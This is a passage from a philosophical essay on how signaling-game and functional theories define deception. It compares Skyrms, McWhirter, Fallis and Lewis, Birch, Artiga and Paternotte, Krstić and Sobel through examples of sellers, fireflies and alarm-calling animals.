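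The definition also doesn't settle every case in which misusing a signal informs the receiver. McWhirter applies it to begging chicks and bluffing mantis shrimp in a doctoral dissertation, *Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, and argues that, contrary to Kant, universal deception is possible in equilibrium. This is consistent with the claim that nobody deceives in a uniform population, because everyone can deceive if they do so in different ways.

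In Game 1, such a population could consist of two equally common lineages of females. In one, land-living females send M1 and amphibious females send M2. In the other, they do the reverse. Aquatic females of both lineages send M3. A male who can't tell the lineages apart learns from M1 or M2 only that the female is not aquatic, and he takes her to the beach. If he knew her lineage, he could tell from her signal whether she was land-living or amphibious. So every land-living and amphibious female misuses her signal, which gives her a payoff of 10 instead of 2 and the male 8 instead of 10. Neither side can do better by changing strategy alone.

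Both lineages therefore deceive under McWhirter's definition, and they still do under the repaired one, since the male would have got his 10 if he had known the lineage. But M1 and M2 only rule out one possibility, and do so correctly, like the empty third cup in the shell game. Anyone who thinks deception requires misleading will call this withholding information, and that seems the better description.

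### Misuse by accident

Artiga and Paternotte imagine a mutation that suddenly makes part of an animal population misuse an existing signal. In the seller's market, a faulty labeling machine could have the same effect, making a quarter of the shops stamp "fine" on everything without any shopkeeper noticing. The figures are the same as in the mixed market, so the shops misuse "fine", they gain, and their customers lose. The shops deceive by McWhirter's definition, but to Artiga and Paternotte a case like this looks more like a collective error.

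They trace the problem to the definition's comparing frequencies and payoffs at only one time, although two populations with the same frequencies may have reached them in different ways. McWhirter could reply, they note, that the payoff clauses pick out misuse that makes the sender fitter, and that such misuse will tend to spread because of this effect, so it won't remain accidental for long.

They answer that this depends on the future, whereas deception without intention depends on the past. They add that the payoff clauses wrongly exclude deceptions that harm the deceiver or help the deceived. The point about the past is the more damaging one here, because nothing has spread yet on the first morning. A defender could accept the verdict about that morning and argue that a definition of *behavioral* deception should use only what an observer can measure, such as who signals what and who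 gains, since a field biologist often has no other evidence. But such a definition would not separate deception from error when the two look alike.

### Uses that would undermine the signal

In a 2011 review of Skyrms's *Signals*, Godfrey-Smith distinguished between *maintaining* and *non-maintaining* uses of a signal. Maintaining uses help to stabilize the way sender and receiver behave. Non-maintaining uses, "if more common, would undermine it", and he counts these as deceptive. Fallis and Lewis turn this into a test. A sender's use of a signal in a given state is non-maintaining if, at some higher rate of use in that state, the receiver would do better to change its current response to the signal.

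In the seller's market, the buyer stops accepting once q passes 1/2, so calling faulty goods "fine" is non-maintaining. She listens only because sound goods are also called "fine". The test depends only on the overall frequencies, so it gives the same result in the uniform and mixed markets. On Godfrey-Smith's view, therefore, the woman who bought the cracked kettle in the uniform market was deceived, but on McWhirter's she was not.

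Fallis and Lewis think the idea "makes a lot of sense", since people who deceive too often tend to lose their audience, but they deny that it defines deception. In Game 3, amphibious females have only two signals and sometimes send M1, which land-living females also use. Selection makes this more common until the amphibious females always send M1, and the male never has a reason to change his response to it. If their use of M1 is deceptive, as Fallis and Lewis hold, then deception need not undermine anything.

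A defender of Godfrey-Smith's test might say that a use that can spread this far without disturbing anyone is becoming part of what the signal ordinarily conveys. Fallis and Lewis partly agree, because they accept that M1 no longer misleads once amphibious females always send it. The remaining dispute is about the transition, when the male's probabilities do move away from the truth but Godfrey-Smith's test does not take this into account.

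Their other counterexample is the reverse, an honest use that is non-maintaining. In system 1.2, amphibious females usually send M2, and when they do, it informs the male. But if they sent it more than eight times in nine, he would switch from the beach to the water. Fallis and Lewis say he would no longer be listening, because he would also have gone to the water with no signal, but that seems wrong. If amphibious females always sent M2, it would make him 82 percent sure that the female was amphibious, and he would go to the water for that reason. The signal would then be too honest to benefit the sender. A defender can exclude such cases by counting only uses that would undermine the signal by making it less reliable.

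### Deception that can become common

Martínez (2015), in *Deception in Sender–Receiver Games*, argues against the link between deception and frequency by presenting games in which deceptive signals can be arbitrarily frequent without stopping information from passing between sender and receiver. As Martínez notes in his later paper, payoffs in these models can depend on the signal sent as well as on the state and the act, so these games, unlike the seller's, are not cheap talk.

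Whether they refute Godfrey-Smith depends on what counts as undermining a signal. According to Fallis and Lewis, Martínez requires the receiver to switch from responding differently to some signals (a *separating* strategy) to responding the same way to all of them (a *pooling* strategy). Their own test requires only that the receiver change its response to the signal in question. In one of Martínez's games, when the sender always uses M3 in S1, the receiver changes its response to M3 but still tells the signals apart. This use of M3 is therefore maintaining on Martínez's test but not on Fallis and Lewis's.

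Fallis and Lewis add that Martínez's test gives the wrong result on another of his own examples. In that example, the sender ends up sending M1 in every state, and the receiver always does the same thing, but only because he never hears another signal. He would still respond differently if he did. They are right that hearing only one signal differs from ignoring them all. But Martínez's reading captures something theirs misses, which is that a receiver who changes one response may still learn a good deal from the sender. The two tests agree about the seller, because at q = 1 the buyer rejects the goods whatever she hears.

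Godfrey-Smith later defined deception differently, but kept the idea that some uses of a signal sustain it and others exploit those uses. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, use the sustaining cases to define what a signal means. Its *functional content* is, roughly, the state or states in which the receiver's response leaves both parties better off than they would be on average without signaling. A signal is deceptive if this content is false and sending the signal benefits the sender and harms the receiver.

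Their example is a mating game in which a quarter of the males are of high quality. High-quality males always send a certain signal, and low-quality males send it a third of the time, so a male who sends it is equally likely to be of either quality. A female gets 2 from mating with a high-quality male, 0 from mating with a low-quality one and 1 from declining. When she receives the signal, mating and declining both give her 1 on average, and she accepts half the time. If low-quality males sent the signal more often, she would do better to decline every male who sends it.

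In the seller's case, the market breaks down because he loses nothing by making false reports. Here, sending the signal reduces a low-quality male's payoff by 1/2, exactly what his chance of mating is worth, so he has no reason to send it more often. The deception is therefore stable at its current rate, even though it would undermine the signal if it became more common. Both sides gain only when the male is high-quality, so the signal means "high quality" and is false when a low-quality male sends it.

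By the same reasoning, "fine" would mean "sound" in both of the sellers' markets, and the lies would be false in both. Strictly, though, Shea and colleagues assign functional content only at an equilibrium, and the market at q = 1/4 is not in equilibrium.

A defender of Godfrey-Smith can also use their account to reply about system 1.2. When the male responds to M1 by going to the beach, he and the female both do better than they would on average without signals, whether she is land-living or amphibious. M1 therefore means "land-living or amphibious", which is true of the amphibious females whom Fallis and Lewis call deceptive.

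## Deception as what an act or trait is for

Probabilities and payoffs don't distinguish a seller who deliberately calls faulty goods "fine" from one who does so by mistake because his shelves are messy. Functional accounts of deception distinguish them by why each seller calls the goods "fine", and count doing so as deceptive only if its function is to mislead people.

### Functions as explanations

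To say what an undesigned thing is for, Artiga and Paternotte use the *etiological* theory of functions, on which a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing exists. Animals have hearts because pumping blood helped their ancestors survive, so pumping blood is the heart's function. The thumping noise a heart makes is a side effect, even though doctors find it useful. An artefact's function comes from its maker's intention instead of natural selection. A screwdriver is for driving screws even if nobody ever uses it, because someone made it for that purpose.

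Artiga and Paternotte then define deception in two clauses. Something is deceptive if and only if:

1. it has the function of misinforming someone, or of keeping someone from acquiring a piece of information; and
2. it does in fact misinform.

The "something" can be a signal, a body part or a way of behaving. The second clause is a success condition, which matters for signals that receivers ignore.

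### Two alarm calls that sound the same

When a capuchin monkey gives a predator alarm by mistake, the call misinforms the other monkeys, but that is not its function. Capuchins have this call because it has often enough warned them of real predators. When a low-ranking monkey gives the alarm to get at food, it calls because the others will be misinformed. The definition separates the two cases without mentioning who gains or loses. Even if the mistaken monkey benefits because it happens to find abandoned food afterwards, its call was not deceptive.

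This verdict depends on what has the function. If the call as a type has it, both monkeys have used something whose function is to warn, and neither has deceived. Krstić (2025), in *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception*, therefore makes functions relative to a context. His example is a vervet monkey named Kitui, who gave leopard alarms whenever a new male tried to join his group. The other monkeys fled into the trees, which kept the newcomer out. Krstić says that in this context, where no leopard is present, the function of the call is to mislead.

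But there is also no leopard when Kitui mistakes a bush for one. The signal and the state are the same in both cases, so the function must belong to the disposition that produced the call, not to the signal-in-state pair. Kitui's mistaken call comes from a disposition to call on seeing a leopard, which has misfired, while his deceptive call comes from a disposition to call on seeing a rival.

The two sellers differ in the same way. One makes a practice of passing off faulty goods, while the other's practice is to describe goods correctly, and it fails when his shelves are disorganized.

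### Why the definition leaves out benefits

Artiga and Paternotte reject the payoff clauses of Skyrms and McWhirter because some lies hurt the liar or help the person deceived. They cite an experiment by Erat and Gneezy in which some participants told a lie that hurt them a little and helped someone else a lot. They also mention Yeroen, a chimpanzee at Arnhem Zoo, who hurt his hand in a fight with another male, Nikkie, and afterwards limped only when Nikkie was around. If the limp made Nikkie leave him alone, it was deceptive, whether or not Nikkie lost anything by doing so.

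The evidence from animals is thinner. Artiga and Paternotte found no real animal whose deception harmed the deceiver or helped the deceived, so they made up examples. They accept that biologists searching for deception should look for senders who gain and receivers who lose, since traits usually acquire their functions by benefiting those who have them, and false information usually leads to worse decisions. In nature, benefit is therefore still part of the history that gives a trait its function, but the definition doesn't specify who has to benefit, and the beneficiary may be a relative.

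### A response that pays in some other state

Birch (2019), in *Altruistic Deception*, offers a real animal example, along with a different definition. His idea is that a deceiver exploits a response that the receiver has for other occasions. A signal S, sent in a state X, is deceptive if and only if:

- (a) sending S in X elicits some behavior B in the receiver;
- (b) it does so not because B benefits receivers in X but because B benefits them in some other state X′, and S raises the probability of X′;
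- (c) the sender sends S in X as part of a strategy; and
- (d) selection has maintained that strategy at least partly because of the payoffs that B produces in X.

Condition (b) contains what Birch calls an *explanatory asymmetry*. A male *Photinus* firefly descends towards a mating flash because descending has led males to mates. It has also led some to predators, but that doesn't explain why males descend. The predator's flash exploits this response, and it raises the probability that a mate is present as well as the probability that a predator is. The increase for a predator is why the flash passed Fallis and Lewis's accuracy test, but it makes no difference to Birch's conditions.

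The seller at q = 1/4 also meets them, provided he keeps up the practice because of the sales it brings. The buyer accepts when she hears "fine" because the word raises her probability that the goods are sound, and accepting sound goods has benefited her in the past. Accepting faulty goods has only cost her money.

Fallis and Lewis treat system 1.2 as a definite case of deception, but by Birch's test the amphibious female does not deceive the male. In this system, amphibious females sometimes send M1, the usual signal of land-living females. The male responds by going to the beach, where his payoff is 8 with either kind of female. If only land-living females sent M1, he would go to dry land instead and get 10. With the actual mixture, dry land would give him only 7.8 on average. He therefore goes to the beach partly because of his payoff there when the female is amphibious, so the asymmetry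 that Birch's test requires is missing.

Birch's animal example is the southern pied babbler, a bird that lives in family groups. Adults give a soft "purr call" when they feed nestlings, and nestlings associate the call with food by 14 days old. Raihani and Ridley found that nestlings were more likely to beg in response to the call if they had not eaten recently. Nestlings also came to associate the call with food sooner if the researchers played recordings of it whenever an adult brought food, which suggests that the association is learned.

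Once the young have left the nest, adults also purr when they have no food, in the minutes after an alarm call, and the fledglings come towards them and away from the predator. According to Birch, the fledglings come because purring has meant food in the past, not because coming has ever saved them from a predator. If he is right, the adults deceive the fledglings for the fledglings' own good. Raihani and Ridley never called this deception in print. Birch suspects that definitions requiring harm to the receiver have discouraged biologists from looking for such cases.

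He is more cautious about whether the deception is altruistic in the biological sense, which requires that it reduce the adult's own survival or reproduction. Calling near a predator is probably risky, but nobody has shown that it has this effect.

However, the example works only if learning about food explains the fledglings' whole response. Birch supposes that the adults' habit persists because fledglings that come when called are more likely to survive. The same advantage should also favor fledglings that come readily or learn the association easily. If selection has worked on the fledglings in this way, escaping predators is part of the reason they respond, and condition (b) fails. Birch says that helpful deception needs a sender with experience of the situation and a receiver without it, and that this is probably why it is rare outside dealings between adults and young. It may also be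 rare because, over enough generations, a deception that helps its victims tends to turn into an honest signal.

Like Skyrms, Birch applies "deceptive" to a signal sent in a state. He adds requirements about the past but doesn't require the sender to benefit. The signal must belong to a strategy, by which he means a pattern of behavior that can pass from one generation to the next by genes or learning. He thinks behavioral ecology mainly explains strategies, and that signals belonging to no strategy are "mere accidents or one-offs" of little interest to researchers in the field.

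### Helpful but ambiguous signals

Birch objects that Artiga and Paternotte's definition counts too much as deception. Suppose a species has one alarm call for both leopards and eagles, and that running for cover works against either. When a leopard comes, the call raises the probability of a leopard, but also that of an eagle, which is absent. By Skyrms's broad standard, the listeners are misinformed. If the call exists because it puts listeners in this alarmed condition, it satisfies both clauses of the definition, although the caller has conveyed as much as its one call allows. Birch's own account does not count the call as deceptive, because running for cover benefits the listeners whichever predator has come.

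Artiga and Paternotte had deliberately left "misinform" undefined, so Birch's objection applies only to one way of completing their definition. In *Deception as Mimicry*, they instead define misinforming a receiver as putting it in a state that represents the world falsely. They use "represents" broadly, so an animal can represent a branch without a concept of branches. The shared alarm call is therefore not deceptive, because it leaves out which predator is coming but doesn't represent anything falsely.

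Artiga and Paternotte reach this answer by treating deception as a kind of mimicry. On their definition, one thing mimics another if it partly copies it and has the function of causing, through that copying, the same representation in the receiver as the original does. The mimicry is deceptive if its function is to cause that representation when it is false. A stick insect's shape makes a predator represent a branch where there is an insect, so it is deceptive. Monarch and viceroy butterflies also look alike, but both taste unpleasant, and a bird that has eaten one learns to avoid both. The bird can't tell which butterfly it is looking at, but Artiga and Paternotte see this as hiding part of the truth, which they no longer count as deception. A seller who falsely says "fine" copies what an honest seller says of sound goods, so that the buyer will represent the goods as sound.

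The reply answers Birch's objection, but it makes the definition depend on a theory of what animals represent. If the male firefly's state represents "a mate or a predator", it is true when a predator flashes, and the definition again excludes the standard example of animal deception. Artiga and Paternotte need a theory that rules out this reading, and they think several would. On the simplest theory, a state represents whatever the animal's internal mechanism has the function of detecting. Males have a mechanism for responding to the flash because it led their ancestors to mates, so the state represents a mate and is false when a predator flashes.

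Artiga and Paternotte's account is close to Birch's explanatory asymmetry, since both depend on past occasions when responding to the signal was beneficial. But Birch's account requires only a response from the receiver, whereas theirs requires an internal state that can be true or false. Artiga and Paternotte accept that if bacteria have no such states, they cannot be deceived, however much their exchanges look like deception.

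### Deceivers that send no signal

Suppose the seller says nothing about the cracked kettle but paints over the crack. The buyer thinks the kettle is sound, and the purpose of the paint is to mislead her. Similarly, some passion flowers have structures that look like butterfly eggs close to hatching, which *Heliconius* butterflies avoid. These structures don't meet one common definition of a signal in biology, which requires that a signal work because the receiver's response to it has also evolved. The butterflies did not evolve a response to imitation eggs.

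In *We Should Move on from Signalling-Based Analyses of Biological Deception*, Krstić concludes from such cases that a general definition of deception should not require a signal. Defining deception as manipulation, an approach he had earlier favored, would also cover these cases. But nobody has a satisfactory definition of manipulation, so he considers the functional account the best available.

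Artiga and Paternotte report that Fallis and Lewis reply by treating even a twig as a limiting case of a sender, so that signaling models can cover the insects that imitate it. The seller's paint fits a signaling model easily. If all sound kettles look smooth, and he paints a quarter of the faulty ones so that they look smooth too, a smooth kettle has a 0.2 probability of being faulty, the same as with "fine". Krstić is right that deception doesn't require communication, but a signaling model still describes how the paint changes the buyer's probabilities. He allows that signal-based analyses have other uses.

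Krstić's paper on self-deception adds a distinction between an act's function and its result. On his view, the heart's function is to beat, and the circulation of the blood is the result. The function of a swindler's lie is likewise to mislead, and the money is the result. Someone can therefore want the result without knowing that it comes from misleading anyone. Some women in Renaissance Venice used an extract of belladonna, a poisonous plant, to widen their pupils, because people thought wide pupils beautiful. Krstić cites modern research suggesting that wide pupils are attractive because they give a false impression of sexual interest. The women could not have known this and so did not intend to mislead, but he counts the practice as deceptive.

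That verdict depends on the explanation behind it being correct. If Venetian women used belladonna simply because it was fashionable, misleading people was not its function. Krstić admits that defining deception and identifying it are separate tasks, and that his definition leaves some cases unsettled. He describes a man who ignores the signs that his wife married him for money. The man may be deceiving himself or avoiding something painful, and it isn't obvious how to tell.

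### Behavior with no history

When the first *Photuris* female imitated a *Photinus* flash, no earlier success explained why she did it. Her flash therefore had no function, and on the functional account she did not deceive the male she caught. The same flash from a distant descendant, with the same effect on a male, is deceptive. Artiga and Paternotte accept this result. They think a trait needs time before it can count as deceptive, just as a signal needs time to acquire a meaning. Their disagreement with McWhirter also commits them to it, because they hold that a sudden mutation that makes animals misuse a signal produces only a collective error.

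They also consider the opposite worry, that deceptive traits never last long enough to acquire functions. Deceivers and their victims keep adapting to each other, so each new trick may soon stop working. Some tricks also work only while they are uncommon. Male scorpion flies offer females an insect as a gift, and some males imitate females to get these gifts from other males. This would fail if every male did it, because none would have a gift to give.

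In reply, Artiga and Paternotte adopt Godfrey-Smith's "modern history" theory, which defines a trait's function as whatever explains why selection has recently maintained it. Feathers, for example, probably began as insulation, but birds now have them largely because of flight. A trait can therefore have a function even if it is fairly new, has not spread to the whole population and may not last.

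This handles short-lived tricks but not the first flash, because nothing had maintained that behavior even recently. Artiga and Paternotte also concede that there may be no principled way to say how recent the relevant history must be.

It is equally hard to say how much history a habit needs before it counts as deceptive. Suppose the seller learns by drawing balls from an urn, as in Skyrms's model. For faulty goods, his urn starts with one ball for "fine" and one for silence, and he adds a "fine" ball each time saying "fine" gets him a sale. He first draws "fine" by pure chance. If the buyer accepts, the urn then holds two "fine" balls, one of them there because he misled someone. After nine such sales it holds ten, nine of them there for that reason. His habit has gradually acquired the function of misleading buyers, so any point at which we say it has become deceptive will be somewhat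 arbitrary.

In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Krstić (2025) says that what a person intends by an act gives the act its function, and Artiga and Paternotte likewise hold that a speaker's intention can give a single lie its function. A seller who calls a cracked kettle "fine" to get rid of it can therefore deceive the first time he tries, while the first firefly could not. This works only because the account uses "function" for both a history of past success and a plan for the future. Artiga and Paternotte regard that breadth as an advantage, since it brings human and animal deception under one definition. But a plan can explain why someone acted even if it fails or is the only one of its kind, whereas a history of selection requires earlier successes.

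## Can one misleading act be deceptive by itself?

A lie misleads a buyer more when the seller rarely lies. Suppose the seller who was honest for thirty years has described 10,000 items in that time, half of them faulty, before he calls a cracked kettle "fine". One of his 5,001 uses of the word is then false, so a buyer who relies on his record gives the kettle about a 0.0002 chance of being faulty. A customer of the seller with q = 1/4 would give it a 0.2 chance, which is much closer to the truth.

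The word "systematically" in Skyrms's definition excludes this lie. Fallis and Lewis can more easily count it as deceptive, because one of their tests of benefit requires only that a signal give the sender a higher payoff than his average in that state. His lie gives him a payoff of 1, compared with an average of almost zero, whether or not he ever repeats it. Most people would say that he deceived her, though they might change their minds if they learned that he hadn't noticed the crack.

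### The seller who did not see the crack

In the standard model the sender always observes the true state, so the seller can't overlook a crack. If we apply the model to a seller who did, his "fine" belongs to the same signal-state pair as a lie, so the model classifies both the same way. The buyer's probabilities shift by the same amount and the seller makes the same sale. Requiring the benefit to explain why senders keep sending the signal doesn't distinguish the mistake from the lie, because that requirement also applies to the pair. If a seller's lies about faulty goods persist because they are profitable, his honest mistakes about them count as deceptive too.

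The obvious fix is to let the state include what the sender observed. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel 2019) describes how economists usually do this, with a joint probability distribution over the facts and the sender's evidence about them. Suppose a seller has 1,000 items, 500 of them faulty. He overlooks the fault in 100 and calls them "fine" in good faith. He sees the fault in the other 400 and lies about 25 of them.

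| Goods, and what the seller saw | Items | Called "fine" | Probability before "fine" | Probability after "fine" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, no fault seen | 500 | 500 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Faulty, no fault seen | 100 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| Faulty, fault seen | 400 | 25 | 0.4 | 0.04 |

When he lies, the probability of the true state falls from 0.4 to 0.04 and the probabilities of both false states rise, so the lie is misleading on any measure of accuracy. When he makes an honest mistake, the probability of the true state rises from 0.1 to 0.16, because the buyer correctly learns that he probably saw no fault.

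But the buyer wanted to know about the kettle. Her probability that it is faulty falls from 0.5 to 0.2 in both cases, so the seller's honest mistake informs her about him but misleads her about what she is buying. Measures of accuracy disagree about the net effect. The logarithmic rule depends only on the probability of the true state, which rises, so it counts the mistake as informative. The Brier score worsens from 1.22 to 1.35. The measures could not disagree if there were only two states, and this example has three only because of the repair. We could return to two by defining the state as just what the seller saw. Saying "fine" in good faith would then raise the probability of "no fault seen" from 0.6 to 0.96, but the model would no longer include the kettle's condition.

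The repair also requires knowledge that an observer seldom has. A neighbor who checked every item could find the 125 false reports but could not tell which 25 were lies. A biologist can see that no leopard is nearby but not whether the monkey mistook the shadow for one.

Even after the repair, some mistakes look the same as lies. Suppose the seller sees the crack and means to put the kettle aside, but picks up the wrong roll of labels and sticks a "fine" label on it. He saw the fault and the buyer received "fine", exactly as if he had lied. Sobel discusses models in which the message that arrives can differ from the one the sender chose. We could treat the wrong label as noise of that kind, but we would have to know which message the seller chose.

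Sobel keeps lying separate from deception, and his definition of lying is easy to apply to the case of the overlooked crack. Some messages have the accepted meaning that the state belongs to a certain set.

- A message is a lie in a given state if its accepted meaning excludes that state.
- It is true if its accepted meaning includes that state.
- It is the whole truth if its accepted meaning picks out that state alone.

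The definition doesn't refer to the receiver or anyone's payoffs. When the sender's information is imperfect, Sobel treats the accepted meanings as being about what the sender observed, so the 100 honest mistakes are true statements and the other 25 are lies. He acknowledges that a court might prefer an objective standard. He also cites an experiment in which Linda Coleman and Paul Kay asked people to judge eight stories that differed in whether a statement was false, whether the speaker believed it was false, and whether the speaker meant to deceive. All three factors affected people's judgments, but the speaker's belief had the largest effect.

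### Lies that nobody has told before

On Artiga and Paternotte's account, a speaker's intention can give a single lie its function. They give the example of Bill Clinton's statement "I did not have sexual relations with that woman," and hold that he deceived those who believed him. They object that accounts requiring systematic gains and losses rule out deceptions that happen only once.

Birch sets such cases aside because behavioral ecologists explain strategies, not individual acts. He is defining a technical term for biologists, and he thinks it should guide research well and hardly needs to match ordinary intuitions. He can therefore consistently agree that Clinton deceived people in the everyday sense. Artiga and Paternotte want one definition for humans and other animals, partly because it is often hard to tell whether a monkey acted intentionally. Birch gives field biologists a good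 reason to ignore one-off acts, but that reason doesn't help the woman with the kettle, who wants to know whether a single sale was deceptive.

A lie told in a new sentence raises a different problem. Artiga and Paternotte imagine someone lying with the sentence "Bob moved from Bristol to Canberra to meet Cailin", which perhaps nobody has said before. A listener would probably believe it, but to apply Bayes' rule we would need to know how often speakers say it when it is true and when it is false, and there is no record of either.

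They explain this by saying that the liar copies what an honest speaker would have said, even if no honest speaker has said it. They argue that copying something that has never existed is common in nature too. The caterpillar of the moth *Hemeroplanes triptolemus* looks like a snake, but not like any particular species of snake.

The explanation seems right. The sentence is new, but the listener knows how people use its words and grammar in other sentences. She would learn nothing from a made-up word, which has no familiar parts. The liar therefore depends on a pattern of mostly honest speech by other people, but he doesn't need any pattern of lying. A signaling model that treats each sentence as a separate signal leaves out the listener's knowledge of words and grammar. Artiga and Paternotte point to work that might help to include it, on how senders invent signals and how simple games combine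 into complex ones.

The first *Photuris* female to imitate a *Photinus* flash also exploited other animals' honest signals, and she misled the male who came. Artiga and Paternotte deny that this was deception. They compare her flash to new signals, which need time to acquire a meaning. The comparison is weak because males already responded to the mating flash before she used it. A better reason to deny that she deceived him is that her imitation had no history behind it, so it could have been as accidental as the wrong label on the kettle.

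They also see it as an advantage that their account can cover one-off deceptions by monkeys that lack complex intentions. But a monkey's first false alarm has no history of success either. Unless the monkey has some simpler aim that could give the call its function, the account has the same problem with this call as with the first firefly.

### Which buyers to count

Even when a seller has told many lies, the effect of any one of them depends on which other sales we count with it. Suppose a seller calls everything he shows first-time buyers "fine" but is always honest with returning buyers. First-time buyers are a quarter of his customers.

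| Buyers, per 1,000 items | Sound goods called "fine" | Faulty goods called "fine" | Probability of faulty goods after "fine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-time (250 items) | 125 | 125 | 0.5 |
| Returning (750 items) | 375 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 500 | 125 | 0.2 |

If we count all the seller's customers together, "fine" lowers the probability that the goods are faulty from 0.5 to 0.2, so his lies mislead. But he lies only to first-time buyers. If we count only them, "fine" leaves the probability at 0.5, so he misleads nobody on a test that compares the receiver's probabilities with the prior.

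A first-time buyer knows that she hasn't been to the shop before but doesn't know that this matters, which makes it hard to base the probabilities simply on what she knows. Birch describes the probabilities in Skyrms's definition as objective ones "from the receiver's standpoint", which leaves open whether they should take account of a fact whose relevance she can't see. If she gave faulty goods a probability of 0.5 after hearing "fine", she would walk away. She buys the kettle because she has heard that what this man calls "fine" usually is, and that reputation comes from all his customers.

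We could narrow the group further, to just this buyer and this kettle, but then there would be no probability left for a signal to change. The kettle is faulty, and as Fallis and Lewis note, every probability is zero or one for a sender who has seen the true state.

McWhirter's definition based on misuse has a similar difficulty, because it compares senders and here there is only one. To apply it, we would have to count the seller as two senders, one who speaks to newcomers and one who speaks to regulars. We could then say that the first misuses "fine".

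A game devised by the economists David Ettinger and Philippe Jehiel, which Sobel discusses, has the same structure. One player, Row, is equally likely to be a simple type, who plays U in both rounds, or a rational type, who plays U in the first round and D in the second. Both types open with U, so the opening move provides no information about Row's type. But the other player, Column, doesn't distinguish between the rounds and knows only that a rational player chooses U half the time overall. After seeing U, Column therefore calculates the probability that Row is the simple type as 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or two in three, when it is still one in two. Column expects another U, responds to that, and loses 7 when Row plays D.

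Sobel counts the rational player's opening move as deceptive. He judges deception by the beliefs the sender expects the receiver to form, whether or not the receiver forms them correctly. Whether the seller's act is deceptive then depends on what he expects newcomers to think. If he picks newcomers because they trust his general reputation, the relevant figure is 0.2.

A regulator may prefer a standard that doesn't depend on the seller's expectations. According to Sobel, the US Federal Trade Commission's guidelines judge a practice by its effect on a consumer who acts reasonably. He points out that "reasonable" could mean taking claims at face value or reasoning perfectly from the seller's actual strategy. A newcomer who relies on a shop's reputation seems reasonable, but one who reasoned perfectly from the seller's strategy would be back at 0.5.

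### What else the seller could have said

Sobel also changes the comparison itself. He asks whether the sender could have sent some other message that would have left the receiver closer to the truth. Write μ(· | m) for the receiver's probabilities for all the states after message m. Then m is *deceptive* in state θ if there is another available message n with μ(θ | n) > 0, a number p that is at least 0 and less than 1, and a distribution ρ that gives θ no probability at all, such that

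μ(· | m) = p × μ(· | n) + (1 − p) × ρ

In words, the beliefs m produces are a mixture of the beliefs n would have produced and some completely false ones. An equivalent test is to divide each state's probability after m by its probability after n. If m and n lead to different beliefs and the true state has the lowest ratio, or ties for the lowest, m is deceptive.

Suppose the seller with q = 1/4 has a faulty kettle. After hearing "fine", the buyer assigns probability 0.8 to "sound" and 0.2 to "faulty". After silence, she would have been certain that the kettle was faulty. Her beliefs after "fine" are therefore a mixture, with weight 0.2 on the beliefs she would have had after silence and weight 0.8 on certainty that the kettle is sound, so "fine" is deceptive. When the kettle is sound, silence would have left her with less accurate beliefs, so "fine" is not deceptive.

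A stricter version treats m as *strongly deceptive* if n would have moved the receiver from the beliefs m produces straight towards certainty of the truth:

μ(· | n) = p × μ(· | m) + (1 − p) × I(· | θ)

As before, m and n must lead to different beliefs and p has the same range, and I(· | θ) assigns probability 1 to the true state. The two definitions are equivalent when there are only two states. Strong deception is unusual when there are more than two, because n has to change the probabilities of all the false states in the same proportion.

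Neither version requires deception to be systematic, because the test applies to one message in one state. It therefore covers the man who lied once in thirty years, whose lie left his buyer at 0.0002 when silence would have left her at 1.

With the repair, the definition also clearly separates honest mistakes from deception. Suppose the kettle is faulty. If the seller saw no fault, silence would have made the buyer wrongly certain that he had seen one. He had no better message than "fine", so he did not deceive her. If he saw the fault, silence would have made her certain of the truth, so "fine" was deceptive. Both results hold under either the Brier or the logarithmic rule.

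The first-time buyers are also easier to deal with. At 0.2 they are clearly worse off than if the seller had stayed silent. Even at 0.5 he deceives them if they would take silence as an admission that the goods are faulty. But he is never silent with them, so his strategy doesn't determine how they would interpret silence, and we have to find that out or make an assumption about it.

To judge a single message, we still need the strategy profile to know how the receiver interprets that message and how she would have interpreted the alternatives. If she reasons correctly from the sender's strategy, her beliefs depend on what he says in every state, including when she isn't there. Sobel also considers a *credulous* receiver, who takes accepted meanings at face value, rules out the states they exclude and keeps the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. Someone can deceive her with a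 sentence that has never been used, whatever his own record, but only because its words already have accepted meanings.

Whether an act is deceptive on this definition also depends on which other messages the sender could have sent. Suppose *Photuris* females have a flash of their own that *Photinus* males would recognize as a predator's. Then the imitation is deceptive from the first night, and it stays deceptive after males have adjusted to it. Without such an alternative, the imitation might not be deceptive, even if the flash and the male's response were the same.

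Comparing messages in this way makes deception very common. Sobel accepts that telling part of the truth is deceptive when the sender could have told all of it, even if the receiver ends up better informed than before. He allows that a doctor who withholds the details of a terminal diagnosis may be deceiving the patient for the patient's benefit. Fallis and Lewis would call that withholding information rather than deception, unless it made the patient's beliefs less accurate. They compare the receiver's beliefs with the prior, and Sobel objects that a receiver who reasons badly might end up further from the truth than the prior whatever the sender did. A sender should always be able to avoid deceiving people, and Sobel's definition ensures this.

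More seriously, the formal definition doesn't require the sender to have any particular reason for sending the message. Sobel informally describes deception as deliberate, and the sender in his model chooses her message knowing what it will do. But if the definition is applied outside the model, a seller who picks up the wrong roll of labels by mistake meets it just as a liar does.

So one act can be deceptive by itself in the sense that it needn't belong to a pattern of deceiving. We might learn from Tuesday's sale alone that the kettle was cracked, that the seller had seen the crack, and that he said "fine" when he could have kept quiet. We have to look at how he and other people use the word to know what the buyer would take it to mean. And we need his intention, or a history in which such mistakes kept happening because they benefited whoever made them, to know that he deceived her and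 didn't just use the wrong word. A person can have the intention the first time. The first firefly had neither the intention nor such a history, so although she misled the male, it was still only an accident.

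## Does a signal that the receiver ignores still deceive?

The first *Photuris* female to imitate a mating flash misled a male by accident. A seller whose customers have stopped believing him has the opposite problem, since he wants to mislead them and can't. Suppose he calls a cracked kettle "fine", hoping to sell it as sound. This can go wrong in at least five ways:

- A cart goes past and the buyer doesn't hear him.
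- She hears him but learns nothing, because she knows that he says "fine" of everything.
- She becomes more confident that the kettle is sound, but not confident enough to buy it.
- She buys it, but pays with a forged banknote.
- The crack turns out to be a scratch. The kettle is sound, and he has told the truth by mistake.

Most people would say that he tried but failed to deceive the woman who didn't hear him, and that he did deceive the woman with the forged note, though he gained nothing from it. They would probably hesitate over the woman who half believed him. Definitions of deception differ on all five cases because they require different kinds of success, and because some classify kinds of signal while others classify individual acts of signaling.

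### When he says "fine" of everything

At q = 1, the seller calls all 500 faulty items in a thousand "fine", but hearing "fine" leaves the buyer's probabilities at 0.5. So on the accuracy test, none of his 500 false reports misleads or deceives her.

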